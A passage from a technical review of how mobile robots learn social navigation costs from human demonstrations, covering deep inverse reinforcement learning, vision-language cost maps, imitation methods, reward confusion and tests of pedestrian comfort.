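Merker and colleagues compared the workload of the last two, using different participants for each. Comparisons were far less physically demanding, with a score of 3.8 against 31.7 on a standard questionnaire. The difference in overall workload, 17.4 against 24.2, wasn't significant.

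In these studies, the person who taught the robot was also its user. A delivery robot mostly affects strangers who see it for a few seconds. If the robot and a pedestrian detect each other 8 m apart and the gap closes at 2 m/s, they meet after 4 seconds, which is too short for the pedestrian to give ten traces. Pedestrians may step aside, but the method that learns from corrections can't use this directly, because it assumes that the person pushes the robot.

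An operator could supply the demonstrations and corrections, but these would reflect the operator's idea of what pedestrians want. Traces could involve both the operator and a pedestrian: a volunteer stands in the hall while the operator drives the robot away, and says when the distance is comfortable. However, this would measure comfort with a robot that is leaving rather than one that is driving past.

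Comparisons are the easiest to collect from the public, since ten passers-by could each answer one question on a screen. The questions can also use animations to show a robot passing 10 cm from someone, which would be unsafe to stage. But if half the people want one thing and half want the opposite, their pooled answers will be nearly random, and the program will estimate a low β, as if a feature were missing.

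When asked to choose between a close pass and a wide one, passers-by also have little reason to mind if the wide one adds 2 m to the robot's trip, whereas the operator does. Passers-by can say which passes they find uncomfortable, and the operator can say how much an extra metre matters. Someone still has to decide how much farther the robot should travel to make passers-by more comfortable.

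## Replacing hand-designed features with neural networks

Someone has to notice that a feature is missing before they can teach it to a robot with traces. A neural network, a chain of simple formulas with many adjustable weights, can instead form its own features while it learns the cost function. The engineer supplies a map, a camera image or the positions of nearby people, and doesn't need to write a formula for closeness.

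### How a network learns a cost map

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the weighted sum of features with a network g:

c(s) = g(f(s), θ)

Here s is a square of the floor grid, f(s) is what the robot knows about that square, and θ now stands for all the network's weights. Calculating c for every square gives a *cost map*, and the planner looks for a route across it with a low total. To train the network, the program predicts how often people would enter each square if the current map were right, and compares this with the recordings:

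∂L/∂θ = Σ (E[μ(s)] − μ̃(s)) · ∂c(s)/∂θ

In the sum over all squares, μ̃(s) is the average number of recorded visits to square s per trip, and E[μ(s)] is the predicted number. Where the model predicts too many visits, the cost is too low and has to rise. The derivative ∂c(s)/∂θ measures how much each weight affects the cost of square s. The program calculates it by backpropagation, working through the network layer by layer from output to input. If the network is a weighted sum, this derivative equals f(s), and the formula becomes the earlier one, E[f] − f̃. Wulfmeier and colleagues write the formula for rewards, which reverses the sign.

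A network can represent the driver's preference for staying about 1 m from the wall. Suppose its only input is the distance to the wall, and training starts with equal costs for the three lanes.

| Distance from the wall | Predicted visits | Recorded visits | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 33% | 10% | +23% |
| 1 m | 33% | 80% | −47% |
| 1.5 m | 33% | 10% | +23% |

As before, a weighted sum learns nothing, because the gaps multiplied by the distances cancel out. A network can combine two units, one for how far the robot is beyond 1 m and one for how far it is short of 1 m. With a weight of 4.2 on each, the model reproduces the driver's choices.

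This network still receives the distance to the wall as an input. To work from a map of walls alone, it would have to combine information from neighbouring squares. Convolutional layers do this by applying the same formula to a small window around every square. A window of 3 by 3 squares reaches one square in each direction, so with 10 cm squares the network needs ten such layers to respond to a wall 1 m away. Wulfmeier and colleagues used wider windows to avoid precomputed spatial features, but this approach works only on a regular grid. They tested the method on simulated toy problems in which 30% of the demonstrated moves were random. It matched the best existing methods on one benchmark and beat them on another with a more complicated reward.

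### Ten million steps in a business centre

*Learning How Pedestrians Navigate* (Fahad, Chen and Guo, 2018) applied the method to people walking through a business centre in Osaka, where 49 range sensors tracked their positions. The training data were 10 million single steps from an area with few obstacles, so the network learned nothing about distance to walls.

The neural network that computes the reward takes 75 hand-designed inputs. Two circles around the walker, with radii of about 3 m and 5 m, form ten zones. Each zone has seven yes/no inputs for whether anyone is there and for their average direction and speed. The other five inputs are three levels of crowding, the distance to the goal and a constant. The network has about 8.7 million weights.

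Fahad and colleagues' model predicted the next step correctly 96.6% of the time, but this is probably an easy test because people mostly keep walking in the same direction. For 1,500 complete walks averaging 16 m, the mean position error was 0.40 m. The model was given each walker's destination and number of steps. Over 4.8 seconds its error was 0.12 m, compared with an average of 0.27 m for an earlier prediction network on other datasets. Fahad and colleagues warn that they can't claim their model is better, because the data were different. They also report that a simulated group split to let others through and then rejoined, although no feature represented groups. It probably helped that the model was given destinations close together for the group's members.

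The inputs limit what this large network can learn. The zones inside the 3 m circle are quarters of the whole disc, so someone half a metre to the left produces the same inputs as someone 2.5 m to the left. The network has to give both the same reward if everything else is equal, so more data can't teach it how much room to leave. Likewise, all speeds above 1 m/s fall in one category, so it can't distinguish a walker from a runner.

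### Reusing old trajectories

Each time the weights change, the program needs a new prediction of how people would move, and producing one can take many simulated drives. Baghi and Dudek (2021), in *Sample Efficient Social Navigation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reuse earlier drives. They estimate Z(θ), the sum of exp(−cost) over all trajectories, from a sample:

Z(θ) ≈ average of exp(−cost(ξ)) / q(ξ)

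q(ξ) is the probability of drawing trajectory ξ, so a trajectory that is twice as likely to appear in the sample counts half as much. The estimate comes from *Guided Cost Learning* (2016), which trains a driving policy on the current costs to supply the sample. Baghi and Dudek take half of their sample from the recordings and half from a store of the policy's past drives. The recordings contain positions but not actions, so they use a constant for the unknown probability of each recorded action.

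Their network takes as input the direction of the goal and hand-designed risk features, which describe where nearby pedestrians are and how likely a collision is. They trained it on 365 pedestrians on a university campus and tested it on 341 others from the campus and 443 on a quieter pavement. In each test, the simulated robot replaced one pedestrian while the others followed their recorded paths.

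The new method needed about 100,000 simulated steps to match the recorded features, while the group's previous deep method had only begun to converge after 10 million. Training time fell from 28.4 to 7.2 hours. With the new method, the robot reached the goal without a collision more often, stayed closer to the path of the pedestrian it replaced and came within 1.2 m of people less often. It also came that close less often than the real pedestrians did, possibly because many of them were walking in groups.

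These results provide little evidence about physical clearance because the simulator treats each pedestrian as a disc 0.2 m across. Two people can pass with their centres 0.3 m apart without a collision, although real shoulders would overlap. A policy with a hand-written reward did much worse, but it is a weak baseline because its reward penalised closeness only below about 0.4 m.

### Fifteen demonstrations at a doorway

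Kathuria, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used inputs much closer to raw data. Their simulated robot has to get through a narrow doorway while a person comes from the other side and never yields. The network receives eight images of the same 6 by 6 m area, divided into 10 cm squares. Three contain the colours of the area seen from above. The others show the past paths of the robot and the person, the person's speed and heading, and the robot's goal. The network produces a new reward map from these images every 0.2 seconds.

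People gave only 15 demonstrations, which left much of the floor unvisited. The researchers therefore added artificial paths from six random starting points near each original one. They also marked places where the demonstrator stopped for at least 3 seconds, because otherwise a path on the grid always seems to keep moving. The artificial paths made the map noisy, with isolated squares where the robot could get stuck, so the researchers added a smoothing penalty to the training:

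Σ Δ² · exp(−D²/2σ_s²) · exp(−Δ²/2σ_c²)

Δ is the difference in reward between two nearby squares, D is the distance between them, and σ_s and σ_c set how quickly the two exponentials fall. If σ_c is 1, a difference of 0.5 between neighbours adds about 0.22 to the penalty, before multiplying by the distance factor, and a difference of 5 adds 0.0001. The penalty therefore removes small fluctuations but leaves sharp edges, such as those at a wall.

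The robot was tested with and without smoothing, doing five runs of each version in 13 new arrangements of starting points and goals. It succeeded in about 92% of runs with smoothing and 82% without, a difference of about seven runs out of 65. ORCA, a standard collision-avoidance program, got stuck facing the person in ten of the 13 arrangements when it followed the shortest path. A version of ORCA that backed up to its starting point when stuck succeeded about as often as the unsmoothed network, but took about 30 seconds longer. The trained robot waited to one side until the person had passed. All the tests took place in the doorway used for training, with one simulated person.

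### A smooth map and a smooth path

The smoothing penalty makes rewards similar in neighbouring squares, but it doesn't make the robot drive smoothly. Suppose every square has the same reward, the goal is 10 squares ahead and 3 to the left, and the robot can move only forward or left. It then has 286 shortest routes, all with the same total reward. These routes have between one and six turns, and the reward map doesn't favour those with fewer.

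A cost map gives each position its own value, but acceleration depends on at least three successive positions, so even a smooth map can't represent a dislike of sharp turns. A planner with its own penalty on acceleration can produce a gentle curve even where the map's values change abruptly. In Kathuria's system, the learned map supplies a route and ORCA turns it into velocities, so how smoothly the robot drives depends largely on ORCA. Kathuria and colleagues also mention an earlier method that gives more weight to demonstrations with less jerk. With a map of positions, however, the robot could learn only where the people in those demonstrations walked. To learn how much people mind braking or swerving, the network would need speed and direction as part of s, or the planner would need a separate smoothness term with a learned weight.

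### Cost maps from vision-language models

A vision-language model, a network trained on large amounts of text and images, can add social knowledge that the demonstrations don't contain. G2-Nav, the planner that Liao and colleagues tested on the SCAND recordings, uses one to judge what the robot's camera sees. Detection programs first list the visible people and objects with their positions and velocities. The model then chooses which type of ground the robot may drive on and scores each relevant object from 1 (least important to avoid) to 5 (critical for safety). It can also give −1 to someone worth following. The cost map is

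C = λ₁C_goal + λ₂C_obstacle + λ₃ Σ s_j N_j + C_ground

N_j is an elliptical Gaussian around object j, with a shape that depends on the object's velocity, and s_j is its score. C_goal rises with distance from the goal, C_obstacle marks occupied places, and C_ground penalises ground the robot should avoid.

The model can recognise a swinging bag and give it more room, although nobody wrote a feature for bags. But Liao and colleagues chose the Gaussian shape and the range of scores by hand, and set the three λ weights by trying combinations on the longest SCAND recording. With a negative score, the Gaussian makes the cost lowest at the leader's position, so the obstacle term has to keep the robot from driving into the leader.

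The evaluation compared G2-Nav with other planners on recordings and in six runs per method along a crowded 150 m campus corridor. These included CityWalker, a network trained on videos of people moving through cities, and Path-etiquette, which has a vision-language model choose among sampled trajectories. They also included the social force planner, which uses the repulsion formula described earlier.

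| Planner | Average gap from drivers' paths | Average time within 0.3 m of an obstacle | Interventions in six runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| G2-Nav | 0.55 m | 6.9 s | 0 |
| CityWalker | 0.60 m | 16.6 s | 24 |
| Path-etiquette | 0.97 m | 10.2 s | 21 |
| Social force | Not tested | 4.4 s | 16 |

A supervisor intervened when the robot was about to hit something or enter a car park. The social force planner spent less time close to obstacles than G2-Nav, partly because it drove in the middle of the corridor or headed for the car park. G2-Nav had the shortest average travel time, at 278 seconds. None of these measures records how comfortable passers-by were.

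Giving every object a score of 3 doubled the average gap from the drivers' paths to 1.12 m. This suggests that the model's scores agree to some extent with the drivers' choices. However, some of the benefit may come from removing irrelevant objects, which the model also normally does.

In the corridor, the online model's scores also arrived about 4 seconds late, while a faster tracker updated people's positions. In a test on the recordings, scoring kept 82% of its benefit with a 4-second delay. This corresponds to a gap of about 0.65 m, slightly worse than CityWalker's. Liao and colleagues add that the model sometimes gives every object the same score, which makes the robot too cautious.

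*Think When It Matters* (Ahmadi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) uses no cost map. When people are close, a vision-language model chooses moves such as "forward" or "left". Otherwise, the robot follows a faster policy, which was trained on a reward with a hand-written penalty for coming within 2 m of a person. The combination had success rates 20% and 3% higher than existing methods on two simulated benchmarks. But the vision-language model takes over only after the robot has spent some of its recent time steps within 1 m of someone, so the faster policy largely determines how the encounter begins.

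### Copying trajectories without a reward

If the robot only needs to behave like the demonstrators, a network can learn their movements directly. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the network to predict the demonstrator's next move from the current situation. It needs no planning during training and does not require finding the right feature weights. However, its errors can accumulate. A robot that drifts 2 cm to one side at every step is a metre off course after 50 steps, where it may have no example to copy.

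*Trajectory Learning with Graph Representations for Social Robot Navigation* (Kartal, Kilic et al., 2026) reduces this problem by training a network on whole trajectories. Given the current situation and a future time, the network predicts where the robot should be at that time. It also predicts a summary of the crowd at that time, so both predictions have to use the same internal description of the encounter.

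A separate network produces the summary. It compresses the positions of the robot and everyone nearby into one fixed-length list of numbers, giving some pairs more influence than others. During training, another network has to reconstruct each person's position from this list.

An operator gave 160 demonstrations in a simulated warehouse, covering four types of encounter with four to seven pedestrians. The researchers compared their method with behaviour cloning and with a diffusion policy, a much larger network that generates moves by gradually removing noise.

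| Method | Mean number of passes within 0.45 m | Closest distance to a person | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning from positions | 0.26 | 0.97 m | 88% |
| Diffusion policy from positions | 0.20 | 1.04 m | 91% |
| Behaviour cloning from crowd summaries | 0.15 | 1.08 m | 98% |
| Whole trajectories from crowd summaries | 0.09 | 1.17 m | 98% |

On five-second outdoor extracts from SCAND, Kartal and colleagues' full method reached 98% of the goals, compared with 53% for behaviour cloning. The full method's average closest distance to people was 1.28 m, compared with 1.39 m for the human drivers. They chose settings without significant fixed obstacles, and their method doesn't guarantee that the robot avoids collisions.

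The crowd summaries form separate clusters for the four types of encounter, which the researchers count as an advantage. But the test drives came from the same four types, so the network may partly be recognising the type of encounter and reproducing the usual path for it. CityWalker, which also imitates without a reward, shows the risk of relying on recordings alone. Its paths matched the SCAND drivers' paths nearly as closely as G2-Nav's did, yet it needed 24 interventions in the corridor. Liao and colleagues attribute its close contacts to its being poorly sensitive to details such as small fixtures on the wall.

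Imitation also lacks the main advantage of a cost function, which is that a robot can apply it to a new layout. An imitating network can only extrapolate from the paths in its training data.

### Whether networks solve the feature problem

*Learning Autonomous Docking Operation of Fully Actuated Autonomous Surface Vessel* (2024), which applies deep IRL to ships, argues that a network given raw sensor data learns both the features and their weights, so nobody has to design features. Kathuria and colleagues likewise claim that learning from images removes the biases of hand-designed features. These claims are partly right, because a network can learn a preferred distance, or a combination such as "close and fast", without anyone choosing the formula.

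But people still choose the network's inputs. Kathuria's map covers 6 m, so the robot can't respond to a person 8 m away. In the earlier clearance example, with a closing speed of 2 m/s, noticing the person at 6 m instead of 8 m reduces the distance between centres from 1.28 m to 0.96 m, whatever the network has learned. The map's 10 cm squares also hide smaller differences in position.

The network's internal design also matters. Kartal's behaviour cloning results are direct evidence, because only the description of the crowd changed, not the demonstrations. The raw positions contained all the information in the summary, but the network used the summary better. Fahad, Baghi and Kathuria didn't compare their networks with a weighted sum of the same inputs, so their results don't show how much the networks contributed.

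A network with many inputs can also rely on an accidental correlation, as the program did in the hall where the person always stood at the wall. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this "reward confusion" when it happens in reward learning. The most direct tests use simulated robot arms. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained networks on about 52,000 pairwise comparisons of trajectories, labelled according to a known true reward. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

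| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards rated these bad policies above the good ones, so the fault was in the rewards, not the policy training. In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached from the front, so the network learned that moving it further back was better, and the robot carried it past the patient's mouth towards the back of the head. In the reaching task, performance fell almost steadily as the researchers left more irrelevant inputs in the data. This suggests that giving a network everything the sensors record is not the safe choice.

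Tien and colleagues' results may exaggerate the danger for deep IRL. They fixed the comparisons before training the policy, so nothing corrected the reward when the robot moved into unfamiliar situations. An IRL program plans with its current costs during training and raises the cost of places that its planned routes visit more often than the demonstrators did. But this corrects mistakes only in the training scenes. Kathuria's network was always shown the same doorway, so it could have learned to wait at a particular spot on that floor without learning to leave room for people. Testing it at a different doorway would help to show which it learned.

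A learned network is also harder to check than a list of weights. *Socially Consistent Multi-Robot Navigation Using Decoupled Planning and Trajectory Coordination* (2026) objects that such "black-box" methods make a robot's behaviour difficult to predict or guarantee. A network that outputs a cost map is easier to inspect than one that outputs only moves, because an engineer can display the map and see whether the cost rises around a person. But that check covers only the displayed scene and has to be repeated if the person or the door moves. If the objective has just two weights, the engineer can calculate from them the longest acceptable detour for any given reduction in closeness.

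Tien and colleagues used saliency maps, which show how the reward responds to a small change in each input. For the reaching task, the map showed that the reward increased as the arm moved away from the target in one direction. This error was not apparent from the high accuracy on new comparisons.

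## Tests of learned objectives on robots among people

In Tien and colleagues' work, the learned rewards predicted new comparisons well, and the rewards' faults appeared only when a policy acted on them. A mobile robot's cost function likewise needs to be tested while the robot drives. Researchers can then measure how closely the robot's motion matches the demonstrator's, how far it stays from people, how long its trip takes, or how comfortable people nearby feel. A robot can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

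### A wheelchair compared with its driver

Kim and Pineau tested their planner, trained on 17 short recordings, against a human driver and the dynamic window approach, a standard planner that takes the shortest path and uses laser readings to avoid obstacles. Each controller made ten runs in a busy university hallway and ten in each of three staged encounters. In the first encounter, a pedestrian walked straight at the wheelchair. In the second, a pedestrian crossed its path from the right. In the third, several people approached while another walked beside the wheelchair towards the goal.

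| Closest distance, time to goal | Driver | Learned planner | Dynamic window planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on | 1.64 m, 10.5 s | 1.62 m, 11.6 s | 1.16 m, 11.0 s |
| Crossing | 1.49 m, 11.6 s | 1.50 m, 11.6 s | 0.75 m, 13.2 s |
| Several people | 1.00 m, 9.5 s | 1.13 m, 8.6 s | 0.86 m, 12.1 s |
| Busy hallway | 0.97 m, 41.3 s | 1.06 m, 49.4 s | 0.73 m, 45.3 s |

The distances are between the centres of the wheelchair and the person. If the wheelchair is 0.7 m wide and the person 0.5 m, a side-by-side pass at 0.75 m leaves a gap of 15 cm. In the crossing encounter, the learned planner's average distance was within a centimetre of the driver's, but with ten runs each, the true averages could differ by about 20 cm.

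The crossing encounter is the most informative of the four tests because the pedestrian's present and future positions lie in different directions from the robot. In a head-on encounter, both lie straight ahead, so a robot that avoids either one will turn aside. When the pedestrian crossed, the driver and the learned planner both headed for the pedestrian's present position and so passed behind them. The dynamic window planner steered away from that position, got in the pedestrian's way and repeatedly had to stop. This result supports one feature of the learned weights, which is that they penalise cells people are entering more than cells people are leaving.

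With several people, the learned planner kept distances similar to the driver's but took different paths. The driver spent a while following the person walking towards the goal, whereas the planner stopped following that person as soon as the oncoming group had passed. Closest distance and time to goal are therefore not enough to show that a robot drives like its demonstrator.

In the hallway, the wheelchair's rider could take over. With the learned planner, the rider supplied 18% of the commands, mostly because the camera's narrow field of view didn't cover people beside or behind the wheelchair. With the dynamic window planner, the rider supplied 68%, often because the wheelchair was stuck in the crowd, so that planner's hallway distance and time largely reflect the rider's driving.

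The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of learning. The dynamic window planner used a different sensor and had no features for where people were heading. Kim and Pineau note that it has worked mostly in static surroundings. A planner with the same features and hand-set weights would have been a better baseline. A separate program could also stop the wheelchair when an obstacle came within about a metre, so some of the distance it kept may have come from that rule instead of the learned weights.

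Kim and Pineau measured how closely the robot's path resembled one a person would drive, as well as distance and time. They call a path with this resemblance socially adaptive, and infer from the resemblance that pedestrians were probably more comfortable.

### Predicting where people walk

Kretzschmar and colleagues first tested their learned model on two sets of recordings. The first contained 81 joint trajectories of four people walking between numbered places in a room, where they had to memorise newspaper articles so that they wouldn't concentrate on walking. The second contained 71 joint trajectories from 12 minutes at a hotel entrance. The researchers divided each set into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four. Their model predicted positions more accurately than their group's earlier method, the social force model and another collision-avoidance formula.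 Every method received the same features and each walker's destination.

Gonon and Billard predicted walks in campus recordings more accurately than Kretzschmar's method for the first 4 seconds. They expect Kretzschmar's method to be more accurate after that, because it is given the end point of each walk, which pulls a wrong prediction back towards the truth. They also counted collisions, defined as two walkers coming within 0.4 m of each other, centre to centre. There were two in the 99 scenes as recorded, four in the predictions that used squared acceleration as the smoothness feature, and none in those that used absolute acceleration. A model that kept everyone walking at constant velocity produced 38.

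The collision count is useful alongside the average position error because it also depends on the direction of each error. If a prediction is wrong by 20 cm along the direction of walking, the person only arrives a little early or late. The same error sideways can reduce a gap of 30 cm to 10 cm.

Ramón-Vigo, Pérez-Higueras and colleagues, in *Transferring human navigation behaviors into a robot local planner*, compared actions instead of positions. At each moment of a recorded walk, they computed the speed and turning rate that their learned policy would choose and subtracted the pedestrian's own. Across six combinations of training and test scenes, the average speed error was between 0.26 and 0.33 m/s, compared with 0.27 to 0.37 m/s for a policy based on proxemics. The learned policy was closer to the pedestrians in all six, but it had an advantage because only it was fitted to recorded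 walks. Each comparison also starts from the pedestrian's actual position, so small errors can't add up as they would on a robot.

In the animation test mentioned earlier, Kretzschmar's ten judges each watched 40 clips, drawn equally from real people and three programs. They took 79% of the real people's clips for human, 68% of the learned model's and 35% of the social force model's. Each source received about 100 judgements, so the 11-point difference between real people and the learned model has a standard error of about 6 points if the judgements were independent. The test is too small to settle whether the judges could tell the learned model from real people.

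Judging an animation is also different from meeting a robot, because someone watching from above can see that two paths won't cross, while a person in the corridor has to guess. *Point of View* (2026), in which participants rated identical robot trajectories from different perspectives, points out that people meet robots in the first person, but researchers rarely validate navigation from that viewpoint.

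### Who makes the room

When a robot and a pedestrian pass safely, the pedestrian may have done most of the avoiding. Gonon and Billard tested their wheelchair on five trips of about 15 m through a busy campus corridor, among pedestrians who didn't know about the experiment. Its average speed over all five trips was 0.82 m/s. It completed four without interruption. On the other, it tried to drive between two standing people, one of them distracted, and a supervisor stopped it remotely because it wasn't leaving enough room.

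Gonon and Billard give several reasons for this failure. The wheelchair's estimate of its own rotation was wrong, so the standing person seemed to be moving. Its cost function approximated the collision penalty poorly at short range, and the motors didn't follow the planned path accurately. The plan also relied on the distracted person to cooperate. Only some of these faults involve the learned objective, so a failed trial doesn't by itself mean the weights are wrong.

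On the successful trips, pedestrians adapted more to the robot than it did to them. Twice, a pedestrian walking ahead of the robot moved farther away from it. In another encounter, the robot began to turn into a pedestrian's future path, but the pedestrian had already turned enough to avoid it. Usually, however, the robot turned in a direction that increased its minimum predicted distance from the pedestrian.

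An engineer could use this distance to estimate how much the robot and the person each contributed to the final gap between them. Suppose they are due to pass with their centres 0.2 m apart. The person steps aside, which raises the predicted distance to 0.9 m, and the robot then turns slightly, which raises it to 1.0 m. The robot contributed only 0.1 m of the 0.8 m increase. If the person had been looking at a phone and had not stepped aside, the same turn would not have prevented a collision.

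Kretzschmar's robotic wheelchair also drove among people in an office corridor. Two people walked towards it side by side and blocked the way. The robot predicted that they would make room, they did, and all three passed. The researchers give no distances, times or ratings for these trials. The trials show that the program can run on a robot and respond to people, but not how often it succeeds.

Kretzschmar and colleagues measured their planner's performance in simulation. They recorded two pedestrians avoiding a third person in a hallway, then replaced the third person with a simulated robot in ten scenarios. They compared their planner with A*, a standard search algorithm, run on the assumption that each pedestrian would keep walking at constant velocity.

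| Planner | Closest distance | Average speed | Time steps with no path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.34 m | 0.56 m/s | 0% |
| A*, planning for 0.2 m | 0.16 m | 0.49 m/s | 1% |
| A*, planning for 0.8 m | 0.38 m | 0.27 m/s | 60% |

With the larger distance, A* usually found no way through and stopped the robot, a failure researchers call the *freezing robot problem*. The learned planner avoided this by predicting that people would give way. But the two pedestrians had been recorded making room for a human walker, so they would have made room in the simulation whatever the robot did. The result therefore supports predicting cooperation from people who cooperate, but provides no evidence about people who don't.

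### A learned cost against a proxemic one

In *Robot Local Navigation with Learned Social Cost Functions*, Pérez-Higueras, Ramón-Vigo and colleagues compared costs learned from filmed pedestrians with a hand-written proxemic cost on an 80 kg tour-guide robot. One learned cost depended on the position and heading of the nearest person, and another on the density of people in three areas ahead of the robot. They also applied the nearest-person cost to everyone in view, and combined it with the density cost. The robot made four runs with each version past people who stood talking and four past people who walked.

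| Cost for people | Standing people: closest distance, time | Walking people: closest distance, time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 m, 50.7 s | 0.20 m, 59.2 s |
| Proxemic | 1.05 m, 71.0 s | 0.38 m, 68.4 s |
| Learned, nearest person | 1.29 m, 54.3 s | 0.20 m, 69.5 s |
| Learned, everyone | 1.69 m, 58.9 s | 0.60 m, 61.2 s |
| Learned, density | 0.87 m, 51.1 s | 0.47 m, 65.3 s |
| Learned, nearest person and density | 1.01 m, 53.3 s | 0.33 m, 60.2 s |

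In both tests, the cost applied to everyone kept the robot farther from people than the proxemic cost did and got it to the goal sooner. Pérez-Higueras and colleagues still preferred the last version for crowds, which brought the robot slightly closer to people than the proxemic cost did. They considered the robot's distances comfortable and its movements smooth, but left asking the pedestrians for future work. They conclude that the improvement over the proxemic cost was not very significant.

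They also set by hand the weight of the learned cost relative to the planner's other criteria, such as following the planned route and avoiding obstacles. Increasing that weight would make the robot keep more distance from people under any version. The trial therefore tested the shape of a learned cost around people, but not a learned trade-off between people, walls and path length.

The robot later gave a 435 m tour of the Royal Alcázar in Seville twice a day for a week. It covered almost 4.5 km among visitors and, according to the researchers, avoided oncoming people smoothly. A long trial like this can reveal rare failures, but this one included no comparison and didn't survey visitors, so it can't establish that the learned cost was responsible for the smooth avoidance.

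### Asking the people nearby

In these trials, researchers never asked the people the robot passed how they felt. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) calls ratings from people who directly experience the robot the gold standard. It also recommends computed measures, because surveys are expensive and hard to repeat. These include collisions, closest distance to a person, shortest time to collision, acceleration, jerk, and the share of the trip spent within a chosen distance of someone. An engineer can use these measures in simulation to reject bad planners before people meet the robot.

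Francis and colleagues also advise reporting how the results are distributed. A robot that passes people ten times at 1 m has the same average closest distance as one that passes them nine times at 1.1 m and once at 0.1 m, but the second robot nearly hit someone.

Test results can also depend on who takes part. Some contributors to the guidelines had seen robots with a good record around the development team collide with visitors, probably because the team had unknowingly learned to keep out of the robots' way. Students who often see robots on campus may likewise rate them differently from the public.

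Three trials from 2026 asked people directly. In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters* (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, 2026), volunteers met a robot one at a time and rated their comfort. Most measures of the motion correlated moderately but significantly with the ratings. The researchers built one predictor from the closest distance, one from the projected time to collision (the distance between robot and person divided by the speed at which they are approaching each other), and one from several measures combined. The combined predictor had an odds ratio of 3.67, which is the difference between, for example, a 50% chance and a 79% chance. Closest distance is therefore useful evidence about comfort, but it can't replace asking people.

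The same group tested whole controllers in *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, 2026). Walkers rated a robot's comfort, smoothness, distance and speed as it passed them. They found a social force controller more comfortable when it took the projected time to collision into account, although this made the robot slower. Both versions scored below two remote-controlled baselines, and the ratings suggest that this was because the operators drove more smoothly. The trial doesn't test inverse reinforcement learning, because the controllers followed force formulas tuned in simulation, but it suggests that a robot could learn something useful from an operator's demonstrations.

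*Look Further* (2026) reports a pilot study in which ten participants compared three ways for a robot to pass them in a corridor. A hidden operator controlled the robot. Participants generally rated the robot lowest when it stopped at a set distance. Some felt anxious when it drove along one side from the start, because it might suddenly change course. Participants felt less safe when it started in the middle and moved over abruptly 2 m or 4 m away from them. They had to imagine using the robot's delivery service, so they may have been more tolerant than passers-by with nothing to gain.

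That anxiety is hard to represent with the usual features. A robot that drives straight along the wall has almost no acceleration and keeps its distance from the person, so its cost is low, but the person can't tell what it will do next.

### Why familiar scenes can't confirm the weights

Good comfort ratings wouldn't show that a robot had learned the right weights. Recordings from a hall where a person always stands at the wall determine only the sum of the weights on people and walls. Robots that differ only in how they split that sum choose the same paths there, so the people they pass have no reason to rate them differently. Cross-validation can't detect a wrong split either, because the recordings held back for testing come from the same hall.

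The tests on filmed pedestrians have a similar weakness. Ramón-Vigo and colleagues trained a policy at a hotel entrance and tested it at a university building, then did the reverse, and found little difference in error. But they describe the two scenes as quite similar and call for more varied ones. In both places, the nearest person nearly always walked in the same direction as the pedestrian or the opposite one, so the test contained few crossings at other angles.

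### A test that separates the features

A better test uses scenes in which the competing weights predict different behaviour. Suppose three robots each have a weight of 1 on path length. The first has the driver's true weight of 0.90 on closeness to people, the second has 0.90 on closeness to walls instead, and the third has 0.45 on each. As before, the wide path lowers closeness by 3.

| Test scene | True weights | Wall only | Half on each |
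|---|---|---|---|
| Person at the wall, 0.5 m detour | Wide | Wide | Wide |
| Bare wall, 0.5 m detour | Near | Wide | Wide |
| Person in open hall, 0.5 m detour | Wide | Near | Wide |
| Person in open hall, 2 m detour | Wide | Near | Near |

The three new scenes together distinguish the robots, but the scene from the recordings doesn't. A single new scene wouldn't be enough. Beside a bare wall, for instance, the robot with half the weight on each feature behaves like the one with only a wall feature.

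The engineer can also measure how wrong the weights are. With a person in the open hall, they lengthen the detour step by step, for example with a row of crates, until the robot stops going around. That happens at

L = 3θ_person/θ_length

This gives the limits found earlier, 2.7 m for the true weights and 1.35 m for the half-and-half weights. The driver has no sharp switching point, but under the maximum-entropy model the driver goes wide half the time at the same 2.7 m, so the engineer can compare the robot with the driver directly.

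Choosing between two candidate sets of weights takes fewer passes than finding the driver's halfway point. At a detour of 2 m, the true weights predict that the driver goes wide 67% of the time, compared with 34% for the half-and-half weights. If the driver makes 30 independent passes and the engineer chooses based on whether most of them were wide, the choice will be right about 95% of the time. These passes must stay out of the training data. If the engineer later uses them to correct the weights, the next test needs new scenes.

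The same approach works for smoothness. The cost functions with squared acceleration and squared jerk gave the same clearance with 4 seconds of warning but different clearances with 2 seconds, so the engineer can record the driver with the shorter warning. A padded dummy should replace the person in these runs, because the jerk version predicts a collision. To test whether the robot depends on people moving aside, the engineer can compare runs with a dummy that moves aside and runs with one that keeps going straight.

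Studies of comfort also need to separate the effects of distance and smoothness. Jafari's remote operators may have differed from the automatic controllers in distance and speed as well as smoothness, so the ratings are only weak evidence of which one mattered. A follow-up could have a robot pass people at 0.4 m or 0.8 m, with either a gradual or an abrupt swerve, while keeping speed and path length the same. Members of the public would experience all four combinations in varying order and rate each one.

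Suppose the average ratings out of 5 are 2.5 for the close, abrupt pass, 3.0 for the wide, abrupt one, 3.5 for the close, gradual one and 4.0 for the wide, gradual one. Then a gradual swerve adds 1 point and the extra 0.4 m adds half a point. The learned cost function should give lower costs to the passes with higher ratings. If it gives the wide, abrupt pass a lower cost than the close, gradual one, it puts more weight on distance relative to smoothness than these people do, even if the robot drives exactly like its demonstrator.

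## Enforced safety limits around a learned objective

A robot can do well in all these tests and still come dangerously close to someone in an untested situation. Its cost function only penalizes closeness, so the planner chooses a path that passes close to a person whenever this reduces other costs by more than the penalty. To guarantee a minimum distance, an engineer has to add a rule that the planner must follow even when breaking it would lower the total cost.

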